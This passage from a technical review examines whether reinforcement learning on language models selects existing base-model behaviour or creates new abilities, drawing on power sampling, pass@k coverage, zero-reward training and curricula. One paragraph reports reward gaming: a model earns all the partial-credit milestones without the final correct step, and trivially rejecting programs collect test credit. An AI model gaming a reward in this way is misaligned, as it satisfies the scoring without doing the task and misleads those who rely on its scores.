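The averaging also hides the difficult steps. The earlier problem has 200 decisions, each right with probability 0.9. If the other 800 tokens in the answer are certain, a correct solution has a perplexity of 1.02, close to the minimum, yet the base model would produce one only 7 times in 10 billion attempts. Likewise, a single step that the base model takes once in a million attempts raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer from 1.20 to only about 1.22.

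The perplexity result shows that the trained model's answers look like text the base model would write, in style, notation and most steps. This supports the view that training selected a persona, and perhaps a strategy. An importance-sampling estimate weights whole answers, so it would count a rare step in full. Two problems would be a small sample for either test.

### Selecting without training

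If the gain from reinforcement learning is mostly selection, better sampling from the base model should recover much of it. Two early methods improved answers without training. Chain-of-thought prompting (2022) gets a model to write out its steps, and self-consistency (2023) samples several solutions and takes the most common answer. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) credit these methods with establishing the value of sampled reasoning.

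Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to match reinforcement learning with no training, reward or answer key. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw answers from the base distribution raised to a power, $p^\alpha$, and rescaled to sum to one, with α = 4. This is a special case of the reweighting formula, with the base model's own log-probability of the answer as the reward and β = 1/3.

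Lowering the temperature sharpens each token's distribution separately, so it can favor different answers than power sampling does. In a variant of Karan and Du's example, a model can write only three two-token answers: *ab* with probability 0.4, and *ba* and *bb* with probability 0.3 each. Power sampling with α = 4 gives *ab* 61% of the probability, because it is the most likely complete answer. Sampling at temperature 1/4 produces *ab* only 16% of the time, because *b* is the more likely first token, by 0.6 to 0.4. The same can happen in a mathematical solution when the more likely first step leads to many mediocre continuations and the less likely one leads to a single good one.

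Computing $p^\alpha$ exactly would require adding up every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 0.25.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The program keeps the new version $x'$ in place of the old version $x$ with probability
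$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')^{\alpha}\,q(x\mid x')}{p(x)^{\alpha}\,q(x'\mid x)}\right\}$$
where $q(x'\mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ when the current text is $x$.
4. After ten such rewrites, the model adds another block and the process repeats, up to 3,072 tokens.

With enough rewrites, the accepted texts would follow $p^\alpha$ exactly. Ten rewrites per block is a compromise, since it already generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH-500. The scores below are percentages, and the GRPO models were trained on the MATH dataset.

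| Model | Test | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval (code) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval (code) | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
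| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | HumanEval (code) | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovers about 86% of GRPO's gain over plain sampling for both Qwen models, and lowering the temperature alone recovers more than half. Power sampling's outputs also stay varied, as its pass@*k* on MATH-500 is above GRPO's for every *k* above 1 and meets the base model's at large *k*. If these numbers hold up, most of GRPO's gain in single-attempt accuracy on this test came from choosing better among outputs the base model already produced.

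The comparison has weaknesses, though. GRPO left the Phi model well below its starting point on code, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) describes that run as a collapse, so beating it proves little. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct also isn't a base model. According to *Sample Where You Struggle*, the table reports the best accuracy from a single random seed. And MATH-500 may favour any method that looks for likely text, because many of its problems may have been in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pre-training data, and memorised solutions tend to have a high probability.

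*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the same sampler, with the same settings, to three base models and found a much smaller gain than Karan and Du did. On MATH-500, power sampling beat sampling at temperature 0.6 by 2.35 to 3.50 points, but the models trained with reinforcement learning scored about 8 to 12 points higher than power sampling. On AIME problems, the trained models led by about 5 to 14 points. For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, power sampling scored 13.75%, while taking the most likely token at each step scored 13.33%. The baseline explains some of the difference from Karan and Du's result, since temperature 0.6 is already a form of sharpening.

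Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, asked whether the power distribution $p^\alpha$ is the right target. Models they fine-tuned to match it came much closer than the samplers do, but the gains were noisy and appeared only for certain models and tasks. They suggest that power sampling works because it finds sequences that have high probability under the base model, not because it matches the power distribution.

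Power sampling's shortfall against reinforcement learning on AIME doesn't refute selection, however. Power sampling selects for likelihood, while reinforcement learning selects for correctness, and a correct answer can be one of the base model's less likely ones. The gap shows only that the base model's confidence is a poor guide to which of its answers to hard problems are right. A sampler with access to the right answers could score much higher, and pass@*k* measures that score.

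### Experiments that control pre-training

Qwen's developers have not published its pre-training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether a behaviour that appears after reinforcement learning was common in that data. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pre-training their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. They used general mathematical text mixed with different proportions of question-and-answer datasets. Reinforcement learning then amplified one mode from the mixture and suppressed the others. According to Qu's summary, changing the pre-training mixture changed which behaviour was amplified.

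This is the cleanest evidence for selection at the level of strategies, because the experimenters introduced the modes themselves. But training may have done more than amplify those modes. Training on GSM8K also improved scores on the harder MATH problems and, to a lesser extent, on AIME, which could be due to better choice of mode, better execution within the mode, or both.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, also trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch, but reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They saved checkpoints during pre-training on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning directly to each one. At the checkpoint after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised GSM8K pass@1 from about 2% to about 18% and also raised pass@32 substantially. When they ran supervised fine-tuning first, the fine-tuning raised pass@32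 and the reinforcement learning that followed lowered it slightly. They argue that sharpening appears only when reinforcement learning follows supervised fine-tuning. They explain this by noting that the model has already seen solutions to the same questions during fine-tuning, so it has little left to discover during reinforcement learning.

The conclusion doesn't generalise easily, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics models had no supervised fine-tuning stage and their curves still crossed. Modern base models may already have been trained on many worked solutions in pre-training, which would make them resemble Bansal's fine-tuned model, but this is hard to check when the training data is private.

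A rise in pass@32 is also weak evidence of new ability, since reweighting alone can produce it. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the curves for the base and trained models often crossed at larger *k*, which Bansal and colleagues did not measure. The prompts also differed, with eight worked examples for the untrained checkpoints and none for the trained models. Training failed with certain random seeds for some of the earliest checkpoints, between 4 and 10 billion tokens, and the reported results come from the runs that worked.

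Other results in the study fit selection quite well. Checkpoints with higher pass@*k* before training also had higher pass@*k* afterwards. Direct reinforcement learning helped less on the harder MATH problems, and adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to pre-training increased the gain much more than quadrupling the model's size did.

### Where coverage grows

Cheng and colleagues measured coverage with 1,024 attempts per problem and found that it can rise or fall. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems, then tested it on mathematics, code, science questions (GPQA) and BoxNet, a planning task in which the model must move coloured boxes to their targets.

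| Test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7 | 46.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |

Single-attempt accuracy rose on every test. Coverage fell on two of the three mathematics tests, and on all three when Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned Google model, received the same training. On BoxNet, coverage rose sharply for both models.

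Some of these differences mean little. GPQA questions offer four options, so 16 blind guesses include the right one 99% of the time, and a fall from 100% mostly means that the trained model repeats the same wrong choice. On the AIME tests, two problems account for each change. The two that Qwen lost in 2024 had only three and one correct answers in 1,024 attempts before training, and blind guessing would produce about one. Cheng and colleagues note that these estimates are sensitive, and their significance test gives p = 0.5 for each exam. One of the two gains in 2025 looks more solid, because the model went from no correct answers on that problem to 24.

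Individual problems elsewhere changed far more. In one CodeContests problem, programs have to add up the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the list first. After training on a mixture of mathematics and code, every program the model wrote was too slow. On another problem, the same training raised the number of successes from 0 to 74. Over the whole test, the trained model failed 22 problems that the base model could solve and solved 12 that the base model had failed in all 1,024 attempts.

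Gemma made the largest jump. On one BoxNet problem, it failed all 1,024 attempts before reinforcement learning and succeeded on 749 of 1,024 afterward. Cheng and colleagues print one attempt from each model. The plan from before training delivers only the red box, while the plan from after training delivers all three and makes a required intermediate move. The original chance of success could have been as high as 0.29%, which the reweighting formula would turn into 73% at a β of about 0.15, so the jump alone doesn't rule out selection. But neither model was trained on BoxNet, so whatever reinforcement learning changed must have carried over from mathematics.

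### Two stages: choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues explain how reweighting could produce both outcomes. Their mathematical model splits an answer into a strategy $z$, drawn from a fixed library, and an execution $y$ of that strategy:

$$\pi(z,y\mid x)=\pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)$$

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of strategies that work on the training problems. Because problems share features, the change spreads to new problems in proportion to their similarity. With a vanishing penalty, the trained model's choices on a new problem $x'$ are the base model's choices restricted to $S(x')$, the strategies that received the most support from training. If $M(x')$ is the set of strategies that work on the new problem and $\pi_0$ is the base model, the chance of choosing a working one becomes

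$$\frac{\pi_0(S\cap M\mid x')}{\pi_0(S\mid x')}$$

Suppose the base model guesses 90% of the time, searches through cases 9.99% of the time, and uses a working strategy 0.01% of the time. If training eliminates guessing and keeps the other two in proportion, the working strategy's share rises to 0.1%. Pass@1024 then rises from about 10% to 64%, although the model has learned no new strategy. If training keeps only the search, the chance of success drops to zero. Cheng and colleagues prove that a benchmark's coverage at *N* attempts depends mostly on problems whose success rate is around 1/*N*, so scores can change greatly on benchmarks with many rarely solved problems, such as BoxNet.

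The theory shows that wider coverage is compatible with selection, but it cannot show that selection caused the wider coverage on BoxNet, because it assumes a fixed library. The coverage theorem also assumes that the model executes every working strategy perfectly, so it leaves out the possibility that training improved execution. Gemma's plans that stopped after one box might have failed through poor execution as easily as through a bad strategy.

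Cheng and colleagues also looked directly for new strategies. For each of 240 questions, they collected 16 answers from Qwen before training and 16 after, then had a language model describe the main strategy in each answer and group matching strategies. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which fits selection. But 487 of the trained model's 3,840 answers (12.7%) used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

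Sixteen answers from the base model are too few to establish that a route is new. A route that the base model takes 5% of the time is missing from 16 answers 44% of the time, and one that it takes 1% of the time is missing 85% of the time. Some of the 12.7% would therefore appear even without training, because a second batch of 16 base-model answers would also contain routes missing from the first. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard way to judge how much a sample has missed, puts the share of further base-model answers that take unseen routes at roughly the number of routes seen exactly once, divided by 16. That is about 6% with one such route per question and about 12% with two. Cheng and colleagues compare the trained model only with the original batch, so it remains unknown how much of the 12.7% is due to training.

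The clearest example is a coding problem about finding places where one pattern occurs near another. All 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 trained answers used binary search, a faster method that repeatedly halves the range to search in a sorted list. The difference is too large to be chance, but the base model could still choose binary search up to 17% of the time. If 1,024 base samples on this problem contained no binary search, that upper limit would fall to 0.29%.

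## Can reinforcement learning succeed where the base model almost never does?

If a model solves a problem once in 20 attempts before training and nearly always afterwards, selection can easily explain the improvement. Problems that the model fails thousands of times in a row are a harder test of that explanation. They are also harder to train on, because reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards can only strengthen successes that appear in its samples.

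### Why zero successes give a zero update

For a prompt $x$, GRPO and similar algorithms draw a group of $G$ attempts and move the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(R_i-\bar R\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $y_i$ (1 or 0), $\bar R$ is the average reward in the group, and the last factor is the change in the parameters that would make that attempt more likely. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, each $R_i$ equals $\bar R$, so every term is zero and the group gives no update. A KL penalty doesn't help at the start of training, because the model still matches its reference and the penalty is already at its minimum.

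A group therefore contributes only if it contains both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts contains both with probability $1-(1-p)^G-p^G$. For groups of eight, this is 57% when $p$ is 10%, 3.9% when $p$ is 0.5%, and 0.08% when $p$ is 0.01%.

Other algorithms have the same problem. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a prompt with no correct attempt contributes nothing under four of them, including the one it proposes, which gives extra weight to hard prompts. *POPE* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which the model keeps improving on easy problems and stops learning on hard ones, no matter how long training runs. In an extreme case from *What Broke & Why*, the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far beyond the base model.

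The zero comes from the sample, though, and the exact gradient is only very small. The gradient of the success probability is

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\mid y\ \text{correct}\right]$$

which shrinks in proportion to $p$. In practice, a run sees thousands of empty groups and, very rarely, one with a success in it. A run that draws more attempts can therefore escape where a shorter one stays stuck. Updates from other prompts also change the parameters that all prompts share, so they can raise $p$ on a problem that has never earned a reward.

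### Changing the starting rate on purpose

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* reports an experiment that varies how likely a model is to produce a target line before reinforcement learning. The line was the one from *Forrest Gump* about a box of chocolates. The researchers made two altered versions of each of four models from Alibaba's Qwen family. They fine-tuned one on a mixture in which a fifth of the examples were the line, and trained the other against the line until it stopped appearing. The original and both altered versions then received the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only answers containing the exact line. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 samples that contained the line before and after reinforcement learning.

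| Model | Line made more likely | Unmodified | Line suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8 → 100.0 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75 → 99.6 | 3.52 → 99.9 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04 → 98.7 | 0.48 → 10.0 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96 → 92.5 | 0.31 → 0.71 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

Every version that started at 0.00% stayed there. Size didn't help, since the unmodified 8B model never produced the sentence, while the 7B model started at 3.52%, stayed flat for about 40 steps, and then learned it almost perfectly. The study calls the 1.7B model a complete failure, but its table shows a twentyfold increase, so the boundary between success and failure is less sharp than the study suggests. Reciting one sentence is also a very limited skill, and a model could fail at it for reasons that don't apply to solving problems.

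### Formulas the model never wrote

Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much the same with scientific calculations in *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*. They collected 72 physical mechanisms, mostly from atmospheric science, in which a familiar formula stops working under certain conditions. For example, the warming effect of extra carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to the increase in concentration when the increase is small, but calculating it for a doubling requires a logarithm. The proportional formula gives 5.35 watts per square metre instead of 3.71.

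The training study used 70 of the mechanisms. The models wrote short programs and earned a reward when the output was correct. Before training, Ran and colleagues drew 1,280 samples per mechanism on problems where the standard formula fails. Qwen3-8B never succeeded on 14 of the mechanisms, and it failed to learn 13 of these with every version of ordinary reinforcement learning and every random seed. The newer Qwen3.5-9B never succeeded on five and learned two of them in training. Across both models, training succeeded in three of these 19 cases.

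A model's success rate before training predicted which mechanisms training would repair. In about 91% of pairs of one repaired and one unrepaired mechanism, the repaired one had the higher starting pass@64. For Qwen3-8B, training repaired 6 of the 32 mechanisms with starting rates below 0.5%, and all 10 of those above 10%. The share repaired rose most steeply at the starting rates where groups of eight begin to contain both right and wrong answers, as the formula for mixed groups predicts. Some of the early successes were flukes. When Ran and colleagues reran the rare correct programs with new numbers, only about half still gave the right answer.

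They also tested whether more training would help by continuing one Qwen3-8B run for another 200 steps, with roughly ten times as many attempts per problem, on eight mechanisms it had failed to learn. The model learned none of them, and the number of mechanisms with a pass@64 of zero rose from six to seven. For seven of the eight, none of about 8,500 attempts per mechanism earned a reward. The model solved every matching problem where the standard formula works. Each group of attempts at a problem was therefore either all right or all wrong, and neither result produced an update.

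A randomised experiment shows that a few worked examples can make reinforcement learning succeed where training had failed. Ran and colleagues took 17 mechanisms on which training had failed and gave the model 0, 1, 2 or 4 worked examples of each before reinforcement learning. The model had written these examples itself, with the correct formula in its prompt. Training succeeded in 16 of 26 cases with examples and in none of the 8 cases without. A single example raised accuracy to only 3.3%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 55%. Across two models, training succeeded in all 22 cases where the examples had brought accuracy to at least 2%, although the researchers chose that threshold after seeing the data.

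The examples supplied the formula and a small success rate, and reinforcement learning produced most of the remaining improvement. Ran and colleagues do not claim that the formula was absent from the model beforehand. It may have been there in some form that the model's attempts never used.

### A long flat phase, then a sudden rise

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can work even when the starting success rate is zero comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers generated families of programming problems, including one based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game. In the game, robots enter a factory carrying strips of coloured tape, and the player builds a machine that accepts some robots and rejects others. The machine is made of pullers, which remove the colour at the front of the tape and route the robot according to that colour, and painters,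 which add a colour to the end.

Sun and colleagues invented a text syntax for these factories and designed new puzzles, so no pre-training text could have contained the solutions. In one family, HAS, the task is to build a factory that accepts only tapes containing a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue. The factory has to track how much of the pattern has already appeared.

The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the HAS puzzles in 128 attempts each. Sun and colleagues trained it on 742 puzzles, with 48 puzzles per step and 16 attempts at each. They tried three reward schemes:

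1. A reward only for passing every test led nowhere.
2. A reward equal to the share of tests passed helped for about 100 steps and then levelled off. Fewer than 0.01% of the programs passed every test.
3. Starting with the second reward and then switching to the first kept the full-pass rate below 1% for about 450 steps. It then rose abruptly to nearly 100%, and the trained model solved the whole family.

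They saw the same pattern with a 14B model from Nvidia and on a second Manufactoria family, where performance collapsed when training went on too long. They call the pattern *grokking*, after an effect in which a small network memorises its training examples and much later starts to generalise. The resemblance is loose, because here the success rate jumps on the training problems themselves.

A sudden rise doesn't require a sudden discovery. Suppose a model has one way of solving a problem, which it uses with probability $p$, and training adjusts the log-odds of using it. Following the exact gradient at learning rate $\eta$ gives

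$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

While $p$ is small, it grows at a rate roughly proportional to $p^2$, so going from 0.1% to 1% takes about seven times as long as going from 1% to 90%. On a chart with an axis from 0 to 100%, the first part looks flat. Real runs rescale their updates and share parameters across problems, so the timing would differ, but one would expect the same general shape when training amplifies something rare.

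The model could have succeeded many times during the flat phase of the HAS run, even if successes were rare. At 768 attempts per step, 450 steps come to about 346,000 attempts, so a success rate of 0.1% would give about 350 full solutions. Sun and colleagues tried to shorten this phase by saving correct answers and putting up to three of them back into training when the same puzzle came up again. The rise came earlier, which could only happen if there were successes to save, although training then converged more slowly. Showing the model its failed test cases and letting it continue also brought the rise forward, but made training less stable.

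*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers another reason for the plateau. It proves, for an idealised version of training on problems of mixed lengths, that a model that has mastered one length goes through a long stretch of near-zero reward before it masters the next. Until the model can reliably solve problems of the new length, most of its rewards go to lucky guesses and push training in random directions. The flukes that Ran and colleagues found could have had this effect.

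### How far the new skill carried

Sun and colleagues measured transfer with a second task, BouncingSim, in which the model writes a program to predict where an object will be after bouncing inside a container. They trained on 6,000 easy problems from six families, each with one complication, such as a rotating container, gravity or several objects. The starting model already solved some of these, so they used the full-pass reward from the beginning. Success stayed near zero until about step 200, then jumped to around 70%.

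| Test after training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| New problems at the training difficulty | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | under 10% |
| Two complications never combined in training | 60–70% |
| Qualitatively new motion, such as perfectly periodic bouncing | near zero |

The model had solved almost none of the combined problems before training. Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to the structure of code, since a program can merge two simulation modules without a new idea. Writing a program that bounces a ball inside a rotating shape was also a popular informal test of language models by early 2025, so the general approach was hardly new to the model.

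Sun and colleagues argue that the model would have to discover new mathematical regularities to solve the periodic cases. But an accurate general simulator would follow a periodic path without needing to recognise it as periodic, so the near-zero score on these cases may also mean that the learned programs were less general than their scores on the ordinary problems suggest.

### Partial credit

Rewarding the share of tests passed distinguishes between failed attempts that a right-or-wrong reward scores the same. With ten tests, the score has eleven possible values and can carry up to 3.5 bits of information about an attempt, while a verdict that is always "fail" carries none. On the HAS puzzles, the checker was already running the tests that provided this information, but the all-or-nothing reward discarded it.

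Partial credit can also reward programs that don't solve the task. A factory that rejects every robot passes every test where rejection is correct, which may be why the reward based on the share of tests passed levelled off so early. On PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family, the share of tests passed rose modestly and then stopped rising, and no program passed every test.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* used a much more informative reward on the AIME problem discussed earlier, whose correct answer is 117 and near-miss is 118. A 32B model graded each attempt against five milestones, from setting up the algebra to subtracting the pair (0, 0), which both cases count. Later milestones earned more, up to 0.6 for all five. The answer 118 also earned 0.6, and 117 earned 1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem 3.9% of the time before training, 10.2% after training with a right-or-wrong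 reward, and 92.2% after training with the milestone reward.

A 3.9% success rate is too high to support the study's claim that the model learned behaviour with vanishing support, since a model that succeeds that often will almost certainly do so at least once in 128 attempts. The reward also contained an outline of the solution, written by people who already knew it, so the model received outside information through its scores. The researchers cite differences between the trained model's solutions and their reference solution as evidence of novelty, but novelty depends on whether the starting model could have written those solutions.

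Partial credit did not help any of the versions that began at 0.00%. For the *Forrest Gump* line, the researchers also based the reward on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's answer into the target. This raised the 1.7B model from 0.48% to 48.8% and the 1.5B model from 0.31% to 7.0%, but the 8B model stayed at zero.

The version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained to avoid the right AIME answer also stayed at zero, although its average reward rose to about 0.6. The scoring scheme gives exactly 0.6 for answering 118, or for reaching all five milestones with a wrong final answer. The model seems to have learned to earn all the partial credit but not to take the last step, because no attempt ever received the higher reward for it.

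### Mixing in easier problems

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used a puzzle that needs no outside knowledge. The model receives a shuffled list of connections that form a star, with branches running out from a centre, and must write the path from the centre to the tip of one branch. The hard version has ten branches with ten nodes on each path. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never earned a reward when trained on this version.

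Three more sophisticated methods also failed. VinePPO credits individual steps by measuring how much each one raises the chance of success. This requires some continuations to succeed, and none did. The second method uses a separate model to judge progress. Prakash and Buvanesh tried judges that could solve 65% and 85% of the hard puzzles, which provided a signal, but the trained model degenerated into repeating characters. The third method rewards a model for getting at least one of several attempts right, which should encourage variety, but training either became unstable or taught the model nothing. All of these methods worked on a small star of three branches, which the starting model solved about 20% of the time.

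When half the training problems were stars with five branches and five nodes per path, the model learned the hard version too, with no change to the algorithm. A model trained only on the five-by-five stars solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten ones.

A rough calculation shows why a middle size helps. Suppose the model picks a branch at random and then looks up each later node correctly 60% of the time. It would solve the smallest star 20% of the time, as observed, the five-by-five star about 4% of the time and the ten-by-ten star about 0.2% of the time. Five attempts at a middle-size puzzle would include a success about one time in five, compared with less than one time in 100 for the largest size. The real model probably did worse on the largest stars, since long lists of connections are harder to search.

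Easier problems give the model feedback on a procedure that the hard problems also require, which Prakash and Buvanesh describe as following a branch to its end, going back and trying the next. Easy problems that the model can solve some other way don't help. When the easy problems had two branches and five nodes, the model learned to check only two branches. When they had five branches and two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly. In both cases it learned the easy half of the mixture but never the hard half. Mixing all the sizes together worked, so the trainer doesn't have to guess the right one.

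Sun and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they replaced partial credit with a sequence of easier Manufactoria puzzles. The model mastered HAS almost completely after a middle stage on matching patterns, but not after an equally difficult stage on reading colours as binary numbers.

### Rewarding novelty

Deliberate exploration pays the model for attempts that differ from one another, so that rare strategies turn up more often. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure difference using the model's own internal activity. They average the last layer's activity over an answer to get a vector $h$, compress it to 512 numbers, and add to the reward a bonus proportional to

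$$h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h,\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_j h_jh_j^\top$$

where the sum runs over the answers in the group and λ is a small constant. Suppose seven of eight answers have the same vector of length 1, the eighth points in a perpendicular direction, and λ is 0.1. Each of the seven gets a novelty score of 0.14 and the odd one out gets 0.91. Even if all eight answers are wrong, their rewards now differ, so the update is no longer zero.

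But the bonus only spreads the attempts over a wider range of answers, so the first information about which ones are right still has to come from a success. The bonus also relies on what the model already represents. When Tuyls and colleagues used the same score, without training, to pick varied answers from a fixed pool, strong models almost always benefited and weak ones gained nothing or got worse.

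Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the novelty bonus and tested it on AIME 2024, where its pass@80 matched the pass@256 of ordinary GRPO. On their tests, the bonus also prevented the loss of coverage at large *k* that ordinary GRPO caused. The trained model's answers were less likely under the starting model than GRPO's answers were, which Tuyls and colleagues take as a sign of movement beyond sharpening. Average likelihood has the same weakness here as perplexity did in Yue and colleagues' argument. The starting model already solved some of the problems on these tests, so the results don't show that a novelty bonus can raise a success rate that is truly zero.

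Evidence from agents, which take several actions before answering, is mixed. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave a search agent a bonus for retrieving a set of passages that no other attempt in the batch had found. The agent became able to solve four more problems but lost the ability to solve three others, and training with the plain reward expanded the range of problems it could solve more. The starting agent already tried 40 to 45 different search sequences per problem, so there was little room for more variety. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), ordinary GRPO roughly matched the starting model's pass@*k* plateau, and a method designed for exploration exceeded it. That comparison used the training tasks, so it doesn't show whether the gain extends to new ones.

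### Which successes began at zero?

A model that fails all $n$ attempts at a task may still have a success rate of up to about $3/n$. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) trains a model on its own reviews of its failed attempts. On two software repair tasks that a 4B model had failed 64 times each, its success rate reached 1.75% and 3.29% after this training. The study describes this as learning from an all-failure start, but a model with a 1.75% success rate would fail 64 times in a row about 32% of the time, and one with a 3.29% rate would do so about 12% of the time. The results are therefore compatible with no improvement.

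| Success | Evidence about the starting rate | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| *Forrest Gump* line, 1.7B model, edit-distance reward | 0.48% of 10,000 samples | small rate |
| AIME problem, milestone reward | 3.9% of 128 samples | small rate |
| Basic BouncingSim problems | some solved before training | small rate |
| Two software repair tasks | 0 of 64 each, so up to 4.6% | cannot tell |
| Three physical mechanisms | 0 of 1,280 each, so up to 0.23% | cannot tell |
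| Ten-by-ten stars | no reward in training | practically zero |
| HAS puzzles | 0 of 128 per puzzle | practically zero |

The three repaired mechanisms could have started with nonzero success rates too low to show up in 1,280 samples, as happened with Qu's Gemma model, or they could have benefited from training on the other mechanisms.

The HAS result is harder to explain as selection from the base model. If each of the 100 test puzzles had 128 attempts, the 12,800 failures limit the starting model's average success rate to about 0.02%. Importance sampling with solutions from the trained model could lower that limit or estimate the true rate. The starting models in both this experiment and the star experiment had already had some post-training, so a zero for either doesn't strictly establish a zero for its base model.

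Neither result rules out selection of a strategy. Textbooks explain how to recognise a pattern by keeping track of a partial match, and the small star model could already find its way around three branches. But neither model could carry the strategy through to a complete answer on the hard version within any budget the researchers tried. The strongest form of the selection account, in which training selects among complete answers, can't explain how they learned to do so, because there were no complete answers to select until partial credit or easier problems had changed the model.

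## Do the theorems make base coverage a hard limit?

Training raised the success rate on the star and HAS puzzles from practically zero. This is consistent with several theorems that seem to rule it out, because they prove something narrower. A method that only samples from the base model and keeps the best answer needs about as many samples as the base model takes to produce a good one. If a method also trains the model, but its only feedback is a verdict on the whole answer, there can be tasks on which it does no better. No theorem shows that a particular mathematics or coding task is one of them.

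### Coverage and pre-training loss

The cleanest result concerns best-of-*N* sampling. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, compare a model $\hat\pi$ with a target $\pi$ that produces good answers, using a quantity they call the coverage profile:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

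The coverage profile, $\mathrm{Cov}_N$, is the probability that, for a random prompt and an answer drawn from the target, the model gives that answer at most 1/*N* of the probability the target gives it. A high value therefore means poor coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that best-of-*N*, with a number of samples proportional to *N*, falls short of the target by an amount of the same order as $\mathrm{Cov}_N$. They call good coverage necessary and sufficient. It can only be necessary for tasks that accept the target's answers and few others, because a model that reaches correct answers by different routes can succeed even when $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is very high.

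A lower pre-training loss does not guarantee better coverage. The loss, cross-entropy, equals the KL divergence from the data distribution plus a constant that is the same for every model. KL is the average of $\log(\pi/\hat\pi)$, while the coverage profile describes its tail, and two models with the same average can have very different tails. Suppose one model gives every good answer $e^{-2}$ times its target probability and puts the remaining probability on bad answers. Another matches the target exactly on 90% of prompts but makes good answers $e^{20}$ times too rare on the other 10%. Both have a KL of 2 nats. With one attempt, the first model succeeds 14% of the time and the second 90%. With 32 attempts, the first reaches 99%, while the second is still at 90% after a million.

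The loss can also be very high when coverage is nearly complete. If a valid answer appears once in 10,000 draws from the data, a training set of 1,000 examples will probably not contain it, and a model that copies the observed frequencies will give it probability zero. The KL is then infinite, even though the model covers all but one draw in 10,000. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that KL kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and that coverage predicted pass@*N* better than KL did for large *N*.

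These results do not cover reinforcement learning. Unlike reinforcement learning, best-of-*N* learns nothing from one prompt that it could use on the next. Chen and colleagues write only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary" for methods like GRPO.

### One prompt with a hidden answer

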